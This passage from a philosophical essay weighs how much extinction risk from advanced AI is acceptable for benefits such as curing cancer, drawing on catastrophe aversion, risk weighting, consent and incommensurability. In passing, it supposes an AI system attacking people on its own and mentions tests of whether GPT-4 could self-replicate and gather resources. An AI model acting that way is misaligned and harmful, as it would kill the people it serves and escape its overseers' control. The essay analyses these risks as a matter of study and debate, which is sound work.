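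Francis avoids this by separating two properties of a claim that philosophers usually treat as one. In his view, how well a claim resists being excluded by stronger claims depends on how bad the harm would be if it happened, while its power to exclude weaker claims depends on the harm multiplied by its probability. The New Yorkers' claims count because death is at stake, but the islander's risk is so small that the islander's claim can't exclude those of the travellers.

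A drawback of this view is that trivial benefits can outweigh a death if nobody knows who will die. Francis accepts that it could be right to prevent migraines for everyone in Texas instead of preventing the death of one Californian chosen at random. He defends this with the example of in-flight entertainment. Its manufacture may cause 100 to 330 deaths a year through air pollution, according to a rough estimate based on its share of the world economy. Most people don't think airlines must therefore remove the screens, but they would if making the screens were sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy.

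Francis's view makes it harder to exclude luxuries and conveniences when applied to AI. No particular person is sure to die in a catastrophe, and if the risk to each person is small enough, the view can't exclude even modest benefits, although billions of people would die together if one happened.

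## Whether one catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths

Suppose the 100 people can have one of two versions of the technology. One version has a 2% chance of killing all of them and otherwise kills nobody. The other is certain to kill two of them, though nobody can tell which two. Either way, each person has a 2% risk of death and the expected number of deaths is two. Jones treats the versions as equally bad, though he accepts that people who think extinction is worse might set lower thresholds than his.

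Someone averse to catastrophes would choose the costly version. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion more generally, as preferring, between two risks with the same expected death toll, the one whose toll varies less. The paper calls the opposite preference catastrophe acceptance. Either preference can be sensible. The US president and vice president fly on separate planes so that one crash can't kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that if one of four planes has a defect and nobody knows which, a family of four should all fly on the same plane. Each person faces a one-in-four risk however the family splits up, and flying together nearly removes the chance that some will be left mourning the others.

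A simple way to express these attitudes is to score an event that kills d people as d^γ, multiplied by its probability. When γ is 1, only the expected number of deaths matters, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. When γ is 1.2, the costly version scores 2^1.2, or 2.3, and the risky version scores 0.02 × 100^1.2, or 5.0, which makes it about twice as bad. A γ below 1 reverses the ranking. Several European countries limit how often accidents of each size may happen, and such limits can also treat one large accident as worse than the same number of separate deaths. If the limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, a regulator would tolerate accidents that kill 100 or more people only a hundredth as often as accidents that kill 10 or more.

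### Equal risks and equal outcomes

Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that spreading risks equally can conflict with avoiding catastrophes. If a danger is certain to kill Ann and can't harm Bob, exactly one person dies. If Ann and Bob instead face independent risks of 50% each, the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does. In a group of 100, if two known people are certain to die, the toll is two. If everyone instead faces an independent 2% risk, the expected toll is still two, but there is a 13% chance that nobody dies and a 5% chance that five or more do. Anyone who prefers the equal risks because they are fairer has to accept a less predictable death toll.

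Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent, but an AI that causes extinction kills everyone together. Everyone's risk is 2% in both versions of the technology, so equality of risk doesn't favor either one. Outcomes are more equal in the risky version, where everyone shares the same fate, than in the version that leaves two people dead and 98 alive.

Marc Fleurbaey, co-author of the argument about Adam and Bill, proposed a rule that takes this into account. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, first works out the equivalent equal welfare of each possible outcome, meaning the level that would be just as good if everyone had it. He then averages these levels, weighted by probability. He calls the result the expected equally distributed equivalent:

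Σ πₛ × φ⁻¹((1/n) × Σ φ(uᵢₛ)).

Here πₛ is the probability of outcome s, uᵢₛ is person i's welfare in it, and n is the number of people. The function φ gives priority to the worse off, as the square root did earlier, and φ⁻¹ converts the average back into units of welfare.

In an example with two people, life counts as 1 and death as 0. If exactly one of them will die, the average square root is 0.5, and squaring it gives an equivalent equal welfare of 0.25. If there is an even chance that both die or both live, the equivalent equal welfare is either 0 or 1, so it averages 0.5. The average is twice as high with the shared risk because one person never dies while the other lives. If each person faces an independent 50% risk of death, the average is 0.375.

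For the 100 people, each with a welfare of 10, the version with two certain deaths scores 9.6 and the risky version scores 9.8. Someone who uses this rule would accept almost a 4% chance that everyone dies to avoid those two deaths. Applied to the world, the rule roughly doubles the weight given to deaths from delaying a cure. Ten million cancer deaths, or 0.12% of humanity, would be as bad as a 0.24% chance of extinction if everyone's life were otherwise equally good.

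Fleurbaey defends this result by pointing out that a population whose members all share the same fate is like one person taking a risk. If the gamble improves everyone's expected welfare and can't create inequality, he sees no reason to forbid it. The usual square-root prioritarian forbids some such gambles, and so has lower acceptable-risk thresholds.

| If the technology works | Usual square-root prioritarian | Fleurbaey's rule with a square root |
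|---|---|---|
| 20 people have 70, 80 have 5 | 9% | 17% |
| 20 have 50, 80 have 10 | 20% | 36% |
| Everyone has 18 | 25% | 44% |

Under Fleurbaey's rule, sharing the gains equally raises the threshold to 44%, the risk each person would accept for herself. A strong concern for equality can therefore make someone more willing to risk extinction if the gains reach everyone.

Oddly, the rule implies that how bad a risk is can depend on the welfare of people it doesn't affect, including people who died long ago. Fleurbaey replies that it isn't absurd to worry about falling below the standard of living of one's ancestors, and that principles of sustainability express a similar worry.

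### Fair chances

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if society evaluates risks by expected utility and respects everyone's own expected utility, it must add up individual welfare, possibly with different weights for different people. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this leaves out fair chances. Suppose either Ann or Bob can have a prize, but not both. Giving it to Ann produces the same total as tossing a coin for it, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance.

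The objection also applies to deaths. The table scores three dangers to Ann and Bob, again counting life as 1 and death as 0.

| Rule | Ann is certain to die | A coin decides which one dies | A coin decides whether both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up expected welfare | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add up the square roots of people's prospects | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Fleurbaey's rule with a square root | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

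Only the rule based on prospects counts singling out Ann as worse, and it ranks one death by lottery and the shared gamble equally. Fleurbaey replies to Diamond that if fair chances matter, having had a chance is part of how well a person's life went, so the welfare figures should already include it. Either way, Diamond's objection doesn't count against a risk of extinction, because that risk gives everybody the same chance of survival.

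### What extinction would destroy besides lives

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a disaster that kills 99% of people and a disaster that kills everyone. As Schubert (2018) explains in *Psychology of existential risk*, Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two than between the last two, because they would think about the individual victims. Parfit himself thought the difference between the last two was greater, because extinction would also destroy humanity's future.

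A disaster that killed 99% of the 8.2 billion people alive would cause about 8.1 billion deaths, and killing everyone else would add 82 million. But if the survivors would have had 800 billion descendants, and each of those lives counts as much as a life now, killing the last 1% would cause about 100 times as much loss as killing the other 99%.

A much smaller future is enough to change the choice between the two versions of the technology. If 900 people will live later, provided the 100 don't all die, the risky version loses 20 lives in expectation and the costly version still loses two. If never existing counts as 0, like death, Fleurbaey's rule also reverses its answer, because the costly version now scores 9.96 and the risky version still scores 9.8. Fleurbaey thinks catastrophe aversion appeals to people mainly because they fear for later generations, and that it loses its appeal once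 the calculation includes everyone who matters. However, his model has a fixed population, so treating people who are never born as if they had died requires an extra assumption.

Giving weight to later generations is a reason to fear extinction in particular, because most of the future might survive a disaster that killed half of humanity if the rest recovered. This reason is separate from the horror of mass death, which the legal scholar Richard Posner tried to price in 2004. According to Rheinberger and Treich, he valued the prevention of extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, multiplying 12 billion people by $28 million each. The $28 million is about three times the value of a life that Jones uses. A threefold increase is much smaller than the effect of counting even a few hundred billion later lives, so critics have called Posner's figure far too low. How much later lives add also depends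 on discounting, as Jones's models showed.

People now alive may also lose more in an extinction, because they care about things meant to outlast them. A researcher who dies of cancer can leave her work to colleagues and her house to her children. If everyone dies, nobody can continue the work or live in the house. This is a reason to give extinction extra weight even if unborn people don't count, though it is hard to say how much. But separate deaths cause years of grief that extinction would not, because it would leave no survivors.

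Extinction is also irreversible. After a disaster that kills some people, the survivors can find out what went wrong and stop. If a version predicted to kill two of 100 people killed ten instead, the other 90 could abandon it. But every death is irreversible for the person who dies, including a death from cancer that an earlier cure would have prevented. Irreversibility therefore makes extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths only if more is at stake than the victims' own lives, such as the existence of later generations or the chance to correct a mistake.

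Someone with a person-affecting view can reply that nobody loses anything by never being born. On this view, the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying is 82 million deaths, about a hundredth of the difference between peace and the 99% disaster. She can still count how much living people want humanity to continue, but she can't give its survival any weight beyond that. If everyone now alive were content to have no children, she would have no objection to humanity ending with them. Many people find that hard to accept, which suggests that they care about the future for its own sake, even if they wouldn't give each possible life the same weight as their own.

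### Aversion to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may care about how an option's good and bad outcomes are distributed, even when utility already reflects the falling value of extra consumption. On her theory of risk-weighted expected utility, a person starts from the worst outcome. She then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If she is averse to risk, the weight is smaller than the probability. For an option with two outcomes, this gives

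worst outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worst outcome),

where p is the probability of the better outcome. One simple risk-averse choice is r(p) = p². A bet with an even chance of 0 or 100 is then worth 0.25 × 100 = 25, instead of 50.

Applying this weighting to the number of survivors produces catastrophe aversion. The version with certain deaths leaves 98 people alive. The risky version is worth 0.98² × 100, or about 96 certain survivors, so it is as bad as nearly four certain deaths. Fleurbaey's rule does the reverse, treating two certain deaths as equivalent to almost a 4% chance that everyone dies.

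Risk weighting also lowers the acceptable-risk thresholds. For the mean welfare of the 100 people, the threshold falls from 44% to about 25%, the value of p at which (1 − p)² × 18 equals 10. If we apply the same weighting to the gamble with extinction in Jones's second model, his threshold falls from 29% to about 16% for faster growth with halved mortality, and from 4.9% to about 2.5% for growth alone. Buchak thinks people should by default be cautious when they choose for others, which would support thresholds like these.

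However, extinction may not be the worst outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that a long future might contain vast amounts of misery as well as happiness. Preventing extinction makes both a long happy future and a long miserable one more likely, and a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the misery.

Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 30% chance of a wonderful future worth 100, a 20% chance of a terrible one worth −100, and a 50% chance of a future worth 0. Extinction is also worth 0. The expected value of survival is 30 − 20 = 10, so survival is better than extinction. With r(p) = p², however, its value is

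−100 + 0.8² × 100 + 0.3² × 100 = −27.

The 0.8 is the chance of avoiding the terrible future, and the 0.3 is the chance of getting the wonderful one. Eliminating a 2% risk of extinction would raise the expected value from 9.8 to 10 but lower the risk-weighted value from −26.7 to −27, so someone this averse to risk would prefer not to eliminate it. If the chance of a terrible future were 5% and the chance of a neutral one were 65%, the same person would prefer to eliminate the extinction risk.

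In another version of the paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew argues that people who judge acts by their consequences for the long-term future should sometimes want to hasten extinction. He expects many readers to treat this as a refutation of one of the premises, but takes no side. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* raises several objections. One is that our choices affect who will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have, so it is unclear whose attitudes should guide us. Another is that even a very risk-averse person might do better to make terrible futures less likely than to end humanity to avoid them. This second objection seems right whenever both options are available, but it doesn't show that caution always means preventing extinction.

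### What people choose in experiments

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people made hypothetical choices about other people's deaths. Thirteen showed catastrophe acceptance, three showed catastrophe aversion, and three were mixed.

In a 1995 study of safety on the London Underground, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents.

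Fairness may explain some of these answers. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to imagine a disease threatening 100 islanders, half of them northerners and half southerners, with too little serum to give everyone a full dose. Giving everyone a small dose would leave each islander with a 10% risk of death. Giving it all to the northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. Either way, the expected number of deaths was ten. All but one person chose equal doses, although this made the death toll less predictable, as in Keeney's argument. When asked which option was fairer, people nearly always named the one they had chosen.

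Other results vary with small changes in the question or the participants. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) compared the certain loss of one unidentified person out of 100 with an independent 1% risk of death for each. Of their 118 participants, 100 approved of the certain loss. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

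Wording also affects which risks people prefer. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered two programmes to fight it. When they described the results as deaths, 78% of participants chose a one-third chance that nobody would die over a programme in which 400 people would certainly die. When they described the same results as lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain. Druckman later gave both descriptions together, and 43% chose the certain result.

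The kind of danger may also matter. A study of electricity generation found strong aversion to nuclear accidents with thousands of deaths, while Rheinberger's study of road accidents found the opposite. His participants behaved as if γ were 0.84, which makes one accident with 100 deaths about as bad as 48 separate deaths. Some said they held officials responsible for many small accidents but considered rare large ones bad luck. An AI catastrophe resembles a nuclear accident more than a car crash, since most victims would have no control over it.

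These studies are weak evidence about extinction. Most used scenarios with fewer than 1,000 deaths, and participants knew the exact probabilities. People may also fail to grasp large numbers, so that the thousandth death hardly affects them. Their answers would then reflect a limit of imagination rather than a considered judgement that each additional death matters less.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, tested Parfit's prediction with 2,507 participants from the British and American publics and British universities. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that nearly wipes out humanity, and extinction. Participants agreed that humanity should prevent extinction, but most didn't think extinction was uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which people could recover.

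Someone who only counts deaths would give the same answer, since nearly all the deaths happen before the last survivors die. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate death and suffering and think little about the long-term consequences. But participants judged extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future.

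## Imposing the risk on people who have not agreed to it

A surgeon who is sure that an operation would help a patient still needs her consent. In Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with heart surgery, the patients are the world's eight billion people, and nobody has asked for theirs. Some critics of the AI companies conclude that benefits that outweigh the risks do not by themselves entitle a company or a state to gamble with other people's lives. These critics could accept every figure in the earlier calculations and still object to who is making the decision.

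### A taxi, a bridge and the first nuclear test

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Almost anyone would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released at the time.

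Häggström names three differences that he thinks give Altman more reason for restraint than the taxi driver has: nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe, the stakes are far higher, and the driver at least asks his passengers. But the potential benefit is also greater, since a cure for cancer is worth far more than five minutes. If one of the passengers were having a heart attack, the family might well tell the driver to jump, but that would still be the family's decision.

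OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't show that the risk was acceptable. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2004) describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a heavy transport crosses it, although the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. Even if the bridge holds, most people would say that she acted wrongly.

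Häggström finds one precedent for risking everyone's lives. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project could not rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and, in a report dated 1946, judged ignition very unlikely but called further work on the subject "highly desirable". Häggström sees a similarity to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged the model "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and added that "further research is needed". We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge in 1945 did not know it, and they went ahead in secret, so nobody else could object.

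### The Faust parameter

Nobody can live without exposing other people to some risk, so demanding consent for every risk above zero would be absurd. Häggström would not object to a 10⁻³⁰ chance that GPT-5 ends civilisation, since crossing a street probably carries a greater one. If the chance were one in a million, the expected number of deaths would already be 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

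In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, defined a person's Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". His definition concerned knowledge and did not mention a cure. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk from continued AI development that someone would tolerate.

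The 2% was the risk Aaronson would tolerate, as he explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* after some readers took it for a forecast. He then separately estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured continuing with extreme caution. Häggström doesn't reveal his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts at well over 10%. Others dispute that estimate. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

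A limit of this kind makes sense for the total risk but not for each release. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Humanity survives *n* independent releases with probability 0.98ⁿ, which drops below one half at the 35th release. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of at most about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

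The risks from each release may not be independent. Suppose the 2% reflects a single doubt, such as whether a training method that all the models share is sound. Surviving the first release would then remove the doubt, and the total risk would stay at 2%. But if the method fails only in more capable systems, early successes are weak evidence that later releases will be safe. Someone also has to track the total across companies. If five companies each held their own total to 2%, and the risks were independent, the combined risk to humanity would be almost 10%.

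### If everyone had a veto

People's Faust parameters differ, and extinction would kill the cautious along with the bold. Giving everyone a veto would respect all of them, but it would also set the limit at the lowest parameter anyone holds, which is surely zero. Hansson points out that you could then stop me from driving in your town and I could stop you from heating your house with coal, and he calls the result "a society of stalemates". Vetoes can also conflict, since a cancer patient could veto a ban on the system as easily as her neighbour could veto its release.

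Häggström accepts this. He writes that individual vetoes would have stopped the technological progress that made people rich. Yet on Hansson's view, anything less than a veto leaves people unable to opt out, so it should not be called informed consent.

Theories of rights have a similar problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation itself. Any cut-off looks arbitrary, and Hansson doubts that rights theories provide a way to choose one. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, is more hopeful that rights-based ethics can determine which risks are acceptable.

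Hansson doesn't judge such risks by comparing total benefits with total risks. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. A repairman could stop it at once, but he would have a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to let the gas out, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to fewer expected deaths (0.9 rather than 10), but Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him. In his talk *Seven Myths of Risk*, he also points out that under standard economics, it isn't acceptable to take money from a rich man to help a poor woman if he objects, yet under standard risk analysis, others may endanger her against her will if the rich man gains enough from it.

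He therefore starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks what can override it. He considers five answers.

1. A greater benefit to anyone overrides the right. This lets some people profit from endangering others.
2. Only a greater benefit to the exposed person overrides it. This would stop nearly all traffic, because a stranger's driving does nothing for me.
3. People may also expose one another to the same risk if the shared practice benefits each of them. This permits driving, but not an exchange of different risks.
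4. A person may be exposed to a risk that belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. She can then live near a factory whose product she never uses, while its customers live near the factory that supplies her.
5. The system must also be equitable, so that she gets a fair share of its advantages.

Hansson added the last condition because the fourth version would allow a protected upper class to leave all the dangerous jobs to workers who are barely better off than they would be outside society. He calls the fifth a preliminary proposal.

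In the example of the 100 people, the technology without compensation lowers each known loser's expected welfare from 10 to 4.9, so it fails both the fourth and fifth versions. If the winners paid enough to bring each loser up to 10.3, the losers would be slightly better off in expectation, even after allowing for the 2% risk of death. The technology would then pass the fourth version but probably fail the fifth, because each winner would still have about 49.

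Equal shares of 18 would pass the fifth version, but if "advantage" means higher expected welfare, they would also pass it at a 40% risk of extinction. Hansson's rule protects people from bearing risks for others' benefit. It doesn't limit how large a shared risk may be, unless we add that a safer system would be more to everyone's advantage. His examples also involve risks that society survives, such as drivers endangering one another year after year while the benefits continue. Hansson observes that good results elsewhere could not even out a nuclear war, and the same is true of extinction.

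### Who would give the consent

Someone still has to judge whether the arrangement is fair and works to people's advantage. One proposal is to ask what everyone would agree to under suitable conditions, for example if they reasoned well and did not know their own place in society. This hypothetical consent can cover foreigners, children and people not yet born, because nobody has to ask them. But philosophers disagree about what such people would choose. Harsanyi thought they would want the highest average welfare, in which case they would accept the gamble in the example at any risk up to 44%. Rawls thought they would care most about the worst position they might occupy, in which case they would refuse it even at zero risk, because success would push 80 people down to 5. Hansson remarks that if people agree only because they all use the same rule for risky choices, the rule already determines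 the answer and their agreement adds nothing.

Future people are a particularly hard case. Someone born in 2150 would lose little if a cure arrived in 2060 instead of 2040, but would never exist if the cure's inventors killed everyone. If we can ask what she would agree to, she would presumably want a very low risk. On the person-affecting view, however, she has no interests to consider.

Häggström wants people's actual consent. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for agreement from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. In the 2025 paper, he calls for election campaigns centred on AI risk and a well-informed electorate, and says we have neither.

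A majority vote can harm the minority. If people voted on the highest risk to allow, the median Faust parameter would win, and close to half could face more danger than they would accept. If 51 of the 100 people stood to gain, they could outvote the 49 who would lose. On Bostrom's reasoning, a cancer patient with a year to live could accept a 92% risk for a cure, but her healthy neighbours would outvote her. The result also depends on what voters know. If the 100 people didn't know who would win and cared only about their expected welfare, they would all vote for the technology, but once they knew, they would reject it by 80 to 20.

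A national vote leaves out nearly everyone at risk. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even if they voted unanimously, the other 96% would not have been asked. Children cannot vote, although healthy young people have the most to lose from a hasty launch. An adult electorate therefore favours people who would benefit from an early launch, unless parents and grandparents vote with the children in mind.

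Unlike a referendum, elected representatives can attach conditions, require compensation, protect a minority by law and reconsider after each release. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson argues that experts should investigate the facts and options but leave the decision to the political process, partly because it allows for bargaining and for values that nobody can quantify. But representatives answer to their own voters. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States first and binding international agreements soon after. A treaty among elected governments, with majority support at home, is probably the closest anyone could come to the world's consent. It would still leave out people who did not choose their rulers, and it would protect later generations only as far as present voters cared about them.

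### What people say when asked

Surveys offer some evidence of what the public might agree to. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Hardin's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) reports that 73% supported robust regulation, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) adds that nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Half expected companies to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards anyway.

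These are clear majorities for slowing down, but the institute published the survey as part of its own campaign for a slowdown. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who didn't endorse the present course, which would include anyone who was unsure.

Poll results on AI risk depend on both the wording and the sample. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two earlier polls that used this sentence. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, while in 2024 only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The difference could come from the year or the setting as well as from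 the people. Respondents could also agree without weighing the risk against any benefit, because the sentence doesn't mention one they might have to give up.

Other surveys come closer to measuring the trade-off but still do not measure it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a questionnaire with a seven-point scale from "Always an opportunity" to "Always a risk". A person who expects both a cure and a 5% chance of extinction has no obvious place on that scale. Respondents in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) explained whether they would accept a described risk in return for the use of generative AI in legal disputes. But they rated the severity of that risk at about 3 out of 5, so we can infer little from their answers about their attitude to extinction.

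None of these results shows what probability of extinction people would accept in exchange for a cure. The 64% who want superintelligence to be safe first may include some who would call a 1% risk safe and others who would insist on one in a million. When a reader told Häggström that he would accept 1% and seriously consider 20%, Häggström replied that this clashed with his experience of ordinary people. He admitted his evidence was anecdotal and said that people should at least be asked.

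A good survey could narrow the range and show that a developer is wrong to assume public support, but it could not supply consent. A patient who told a pollster that she approved of heart surgery has not agreed to have an operation. Survey respondents answer in a few minutes, often about something they have never considered, and their answers don't commit them to anything.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until both scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would therefore continue if scientists agreed that a system was safe but the public did not want it. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, and the Center for AI Safety's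 *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later counted more than 50,000 signatories.

The statement doesn't specify which public it means or how strong the support must be. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was OK, and that "We did", but the institute had asked only 2,000 Americans. Public support could mean a worldwide majority, a treaty or a favourable American poll, and a developer could meet the last of these conditions while ignoring most of the people at risk.

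### Deaths that a ban would allow

People who die waiting for a cure haven't agreed to that either. Bostrom answers the slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies by saying that one could equally claim that everyone dies if nobody builds it. Aaronson argues that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were protecting the world, but made it depend more on fossil fuels and so helped to cause climate change. He also asks who gave earlier inventors the right to release the printing press and the car, and by what right anyone would now take generative AI away. The printing press could not have killed everyone, so it is a weak precedent for this risk. But if Aaronson is right about nuclear power, preventing a technology can also harm people who were never consulted.

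The usual view is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. A surgeon may not kill one healthy person and use her organs to save five, even though more people would live. On this view, a developer whose system wipes out humanity has killed people, whereas a developer who never builds it has only failed to save people with cancer.

That description fits some cases better than others. If an AI system attacks people on its own, its developer is like someone who let a tiger loose. If a terrorist uses the system to make a virus, the terrorist does the killing, and the developer's part is closer to supplying the weapon. A ban also differs from a decision not to build, because a government that stops a willing developer resembles someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns. Most people would call that doing harm. But if the lifeguard can reach the water only by driving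 through a crowd that never agreed to let him through, holding him back protects the crowd. So whether a ban wrongs the sick depends partly on whether the developer was entitled to impose the risk, and the distinction between doing and allowing isn't enough to decide that.

Lack of consent can still affect how much risk is acceptable. For people now alive, the threshold for a cure for cancer was about 7% when all lost years counted equally. If a year lost to an AI catastrophe counts ten times as much as a year lost to cancer, the threshold falls to about 0.7%. If it counts a hundred times as much, the threshold falls to about 0.07%.

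The extra weight may also be too great when the people in danger are the people who would benefit. A heart surgeon may kill the patient she is trying to save, but nobody thinks this makes the operation wrong if the patient agreed to it. Doctors may also operate without consent on an unconscious patient who will die without treatment, because they can't ask her. Governments, however, can ask most of the world's adults whether they accept the risk. If a finished cure for cancer were waiting, about ten million people would die of the disease during a year spent on votes and treaties. Nobody has such a cure yet, so governments could ask while research continues. They would also have to ask the sick, who have as much reason to object to a ban imposed without their agreement as others have to object to the technology being launched without theirs.

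## Whether the outcomes and their probabilities can be put on one scale

People who vote on the technology, or negotiate a treaty about it, still have to compare a cure with a catastrophe. Most of the rules discussed so far work only if they can put numbers on how good or bad each outcome is and how likely it is. But there may be no common measure of the value of curing cancer and the value of humanity's survival. Even if there is one, perhaps nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to use it.

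### Ranking without measuring

Philosophers use "incommensurable" for what Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Here it means only that two things have no common scale. Incomparability is more extreme. Two things are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive comparison holds between them.

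Someone may be sure that extinction is worse than a ten-year delay in curing cancer but have no idea how many times worse. For her, the two are comparable but incommensurable. Her ranking would be enough to choose between certain extinction and a certain delay, but the real choice is between a delay and a chance of extinction. A 2% chance of extinction is less than half as bad as the delay if extinction is 20 times as bad, but four times as bad as the delay if extinction is 200 times as bad.

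She might reply that humanity's survival outranks every other good, so no amount of medicine could make up for losing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, James Griffin called this kind of superiority "trumping". This view gives clear but very demanding answers about gambles. She would have to refuse a cure for cancer that raised the chance of extinction by one in a trillion.

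### A slightly better cure

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable.

The same can happen with a cure. Suppose Maya sits on a government panel that must approve or refuse an AI system that will cure cancer but has a 3% chance of killing everyone. After long thought, she finds neither decision better than the other. The developers then improve the cure so that it causes less nausea. If approval and refusal had been exactly equally good, this would make approval better, but Maya may reasonably remain undecided.

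Maya may be undecided because either approval or refusal is better and she can't tell which. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers a similar objection with the example of a person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and likes neither more. A slightly more fragrant tea would be better than the first tea, but she still might not prefer it to the coffee. Ignorance can hardly explain this, since she would know which drink she liked better. This reply works for tastes, because the drinker is the authority on what she likes. Maya is not an authority on what is best for eight billion people, so ignorance may well explain her indecision.

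Another explanation is vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. The philosopher John Broome thinks "better than" is vague in the same way, so there may be no definite answer to which of Maya's options is better.

Chang proposes instead that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. To apply her argument to Maya's case, imagine a series of cures, each saving a thousand fewer patients a year than the one before. The last cure saves hardly anyone, so refusing it is plainly better than taking a 3% risk of extinction. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable options incomparable. So if refusal is comparable with approving the last cure, it is also comparable with approving the one before, and so on back to the original. Since neither option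 was better in the original case and they were not equally good, they must be on a par. Critics suspect that this resembles the fallacy that a man can never go bald because losing a single hair never makes him bald. Chang denies that her argument depends on vagueness, and philosophers still disagree about it.

If she is right, the acceptable-risk threshold may be a range instead of a single number. Maya might be sure that the cure is worth a 0.1% risk but not a 20% risk, while for many risks in between, approval and refusal are on a par, so either decision would be reasonable.

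A series of reasonable decisions can end badly. Suppose Maya's panel approves the 3% system, a later panel withdraws the approval, and a third panel approves a rival system with the same cure and a 4% risk. If refusal is on a par with both systems, each decision was reasonable by itself, but people end up with a clearly worse system than the first. Broome answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that refusing the 3% system is also a decision to refuse anything worse. A later panel may approve the 4% system only if it disowns the earlier refusal.

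### Trades people already make

People can choose between options without measuring them on one scale. This limits what economists can conclude from everyday comparisons, such as when workers accept danger for higher pay or health services decide which drugs are worth their price. Someone who chooses law over a music career that was on a par with it has not judged law to be better. A government that bans a dangerous technology may likewise be choosing between options on a par, so the ban alone doesn't show that it judged the risk to outweigh the cure. This weakens the earlier argument that any decision about AI already relies on a single scale.

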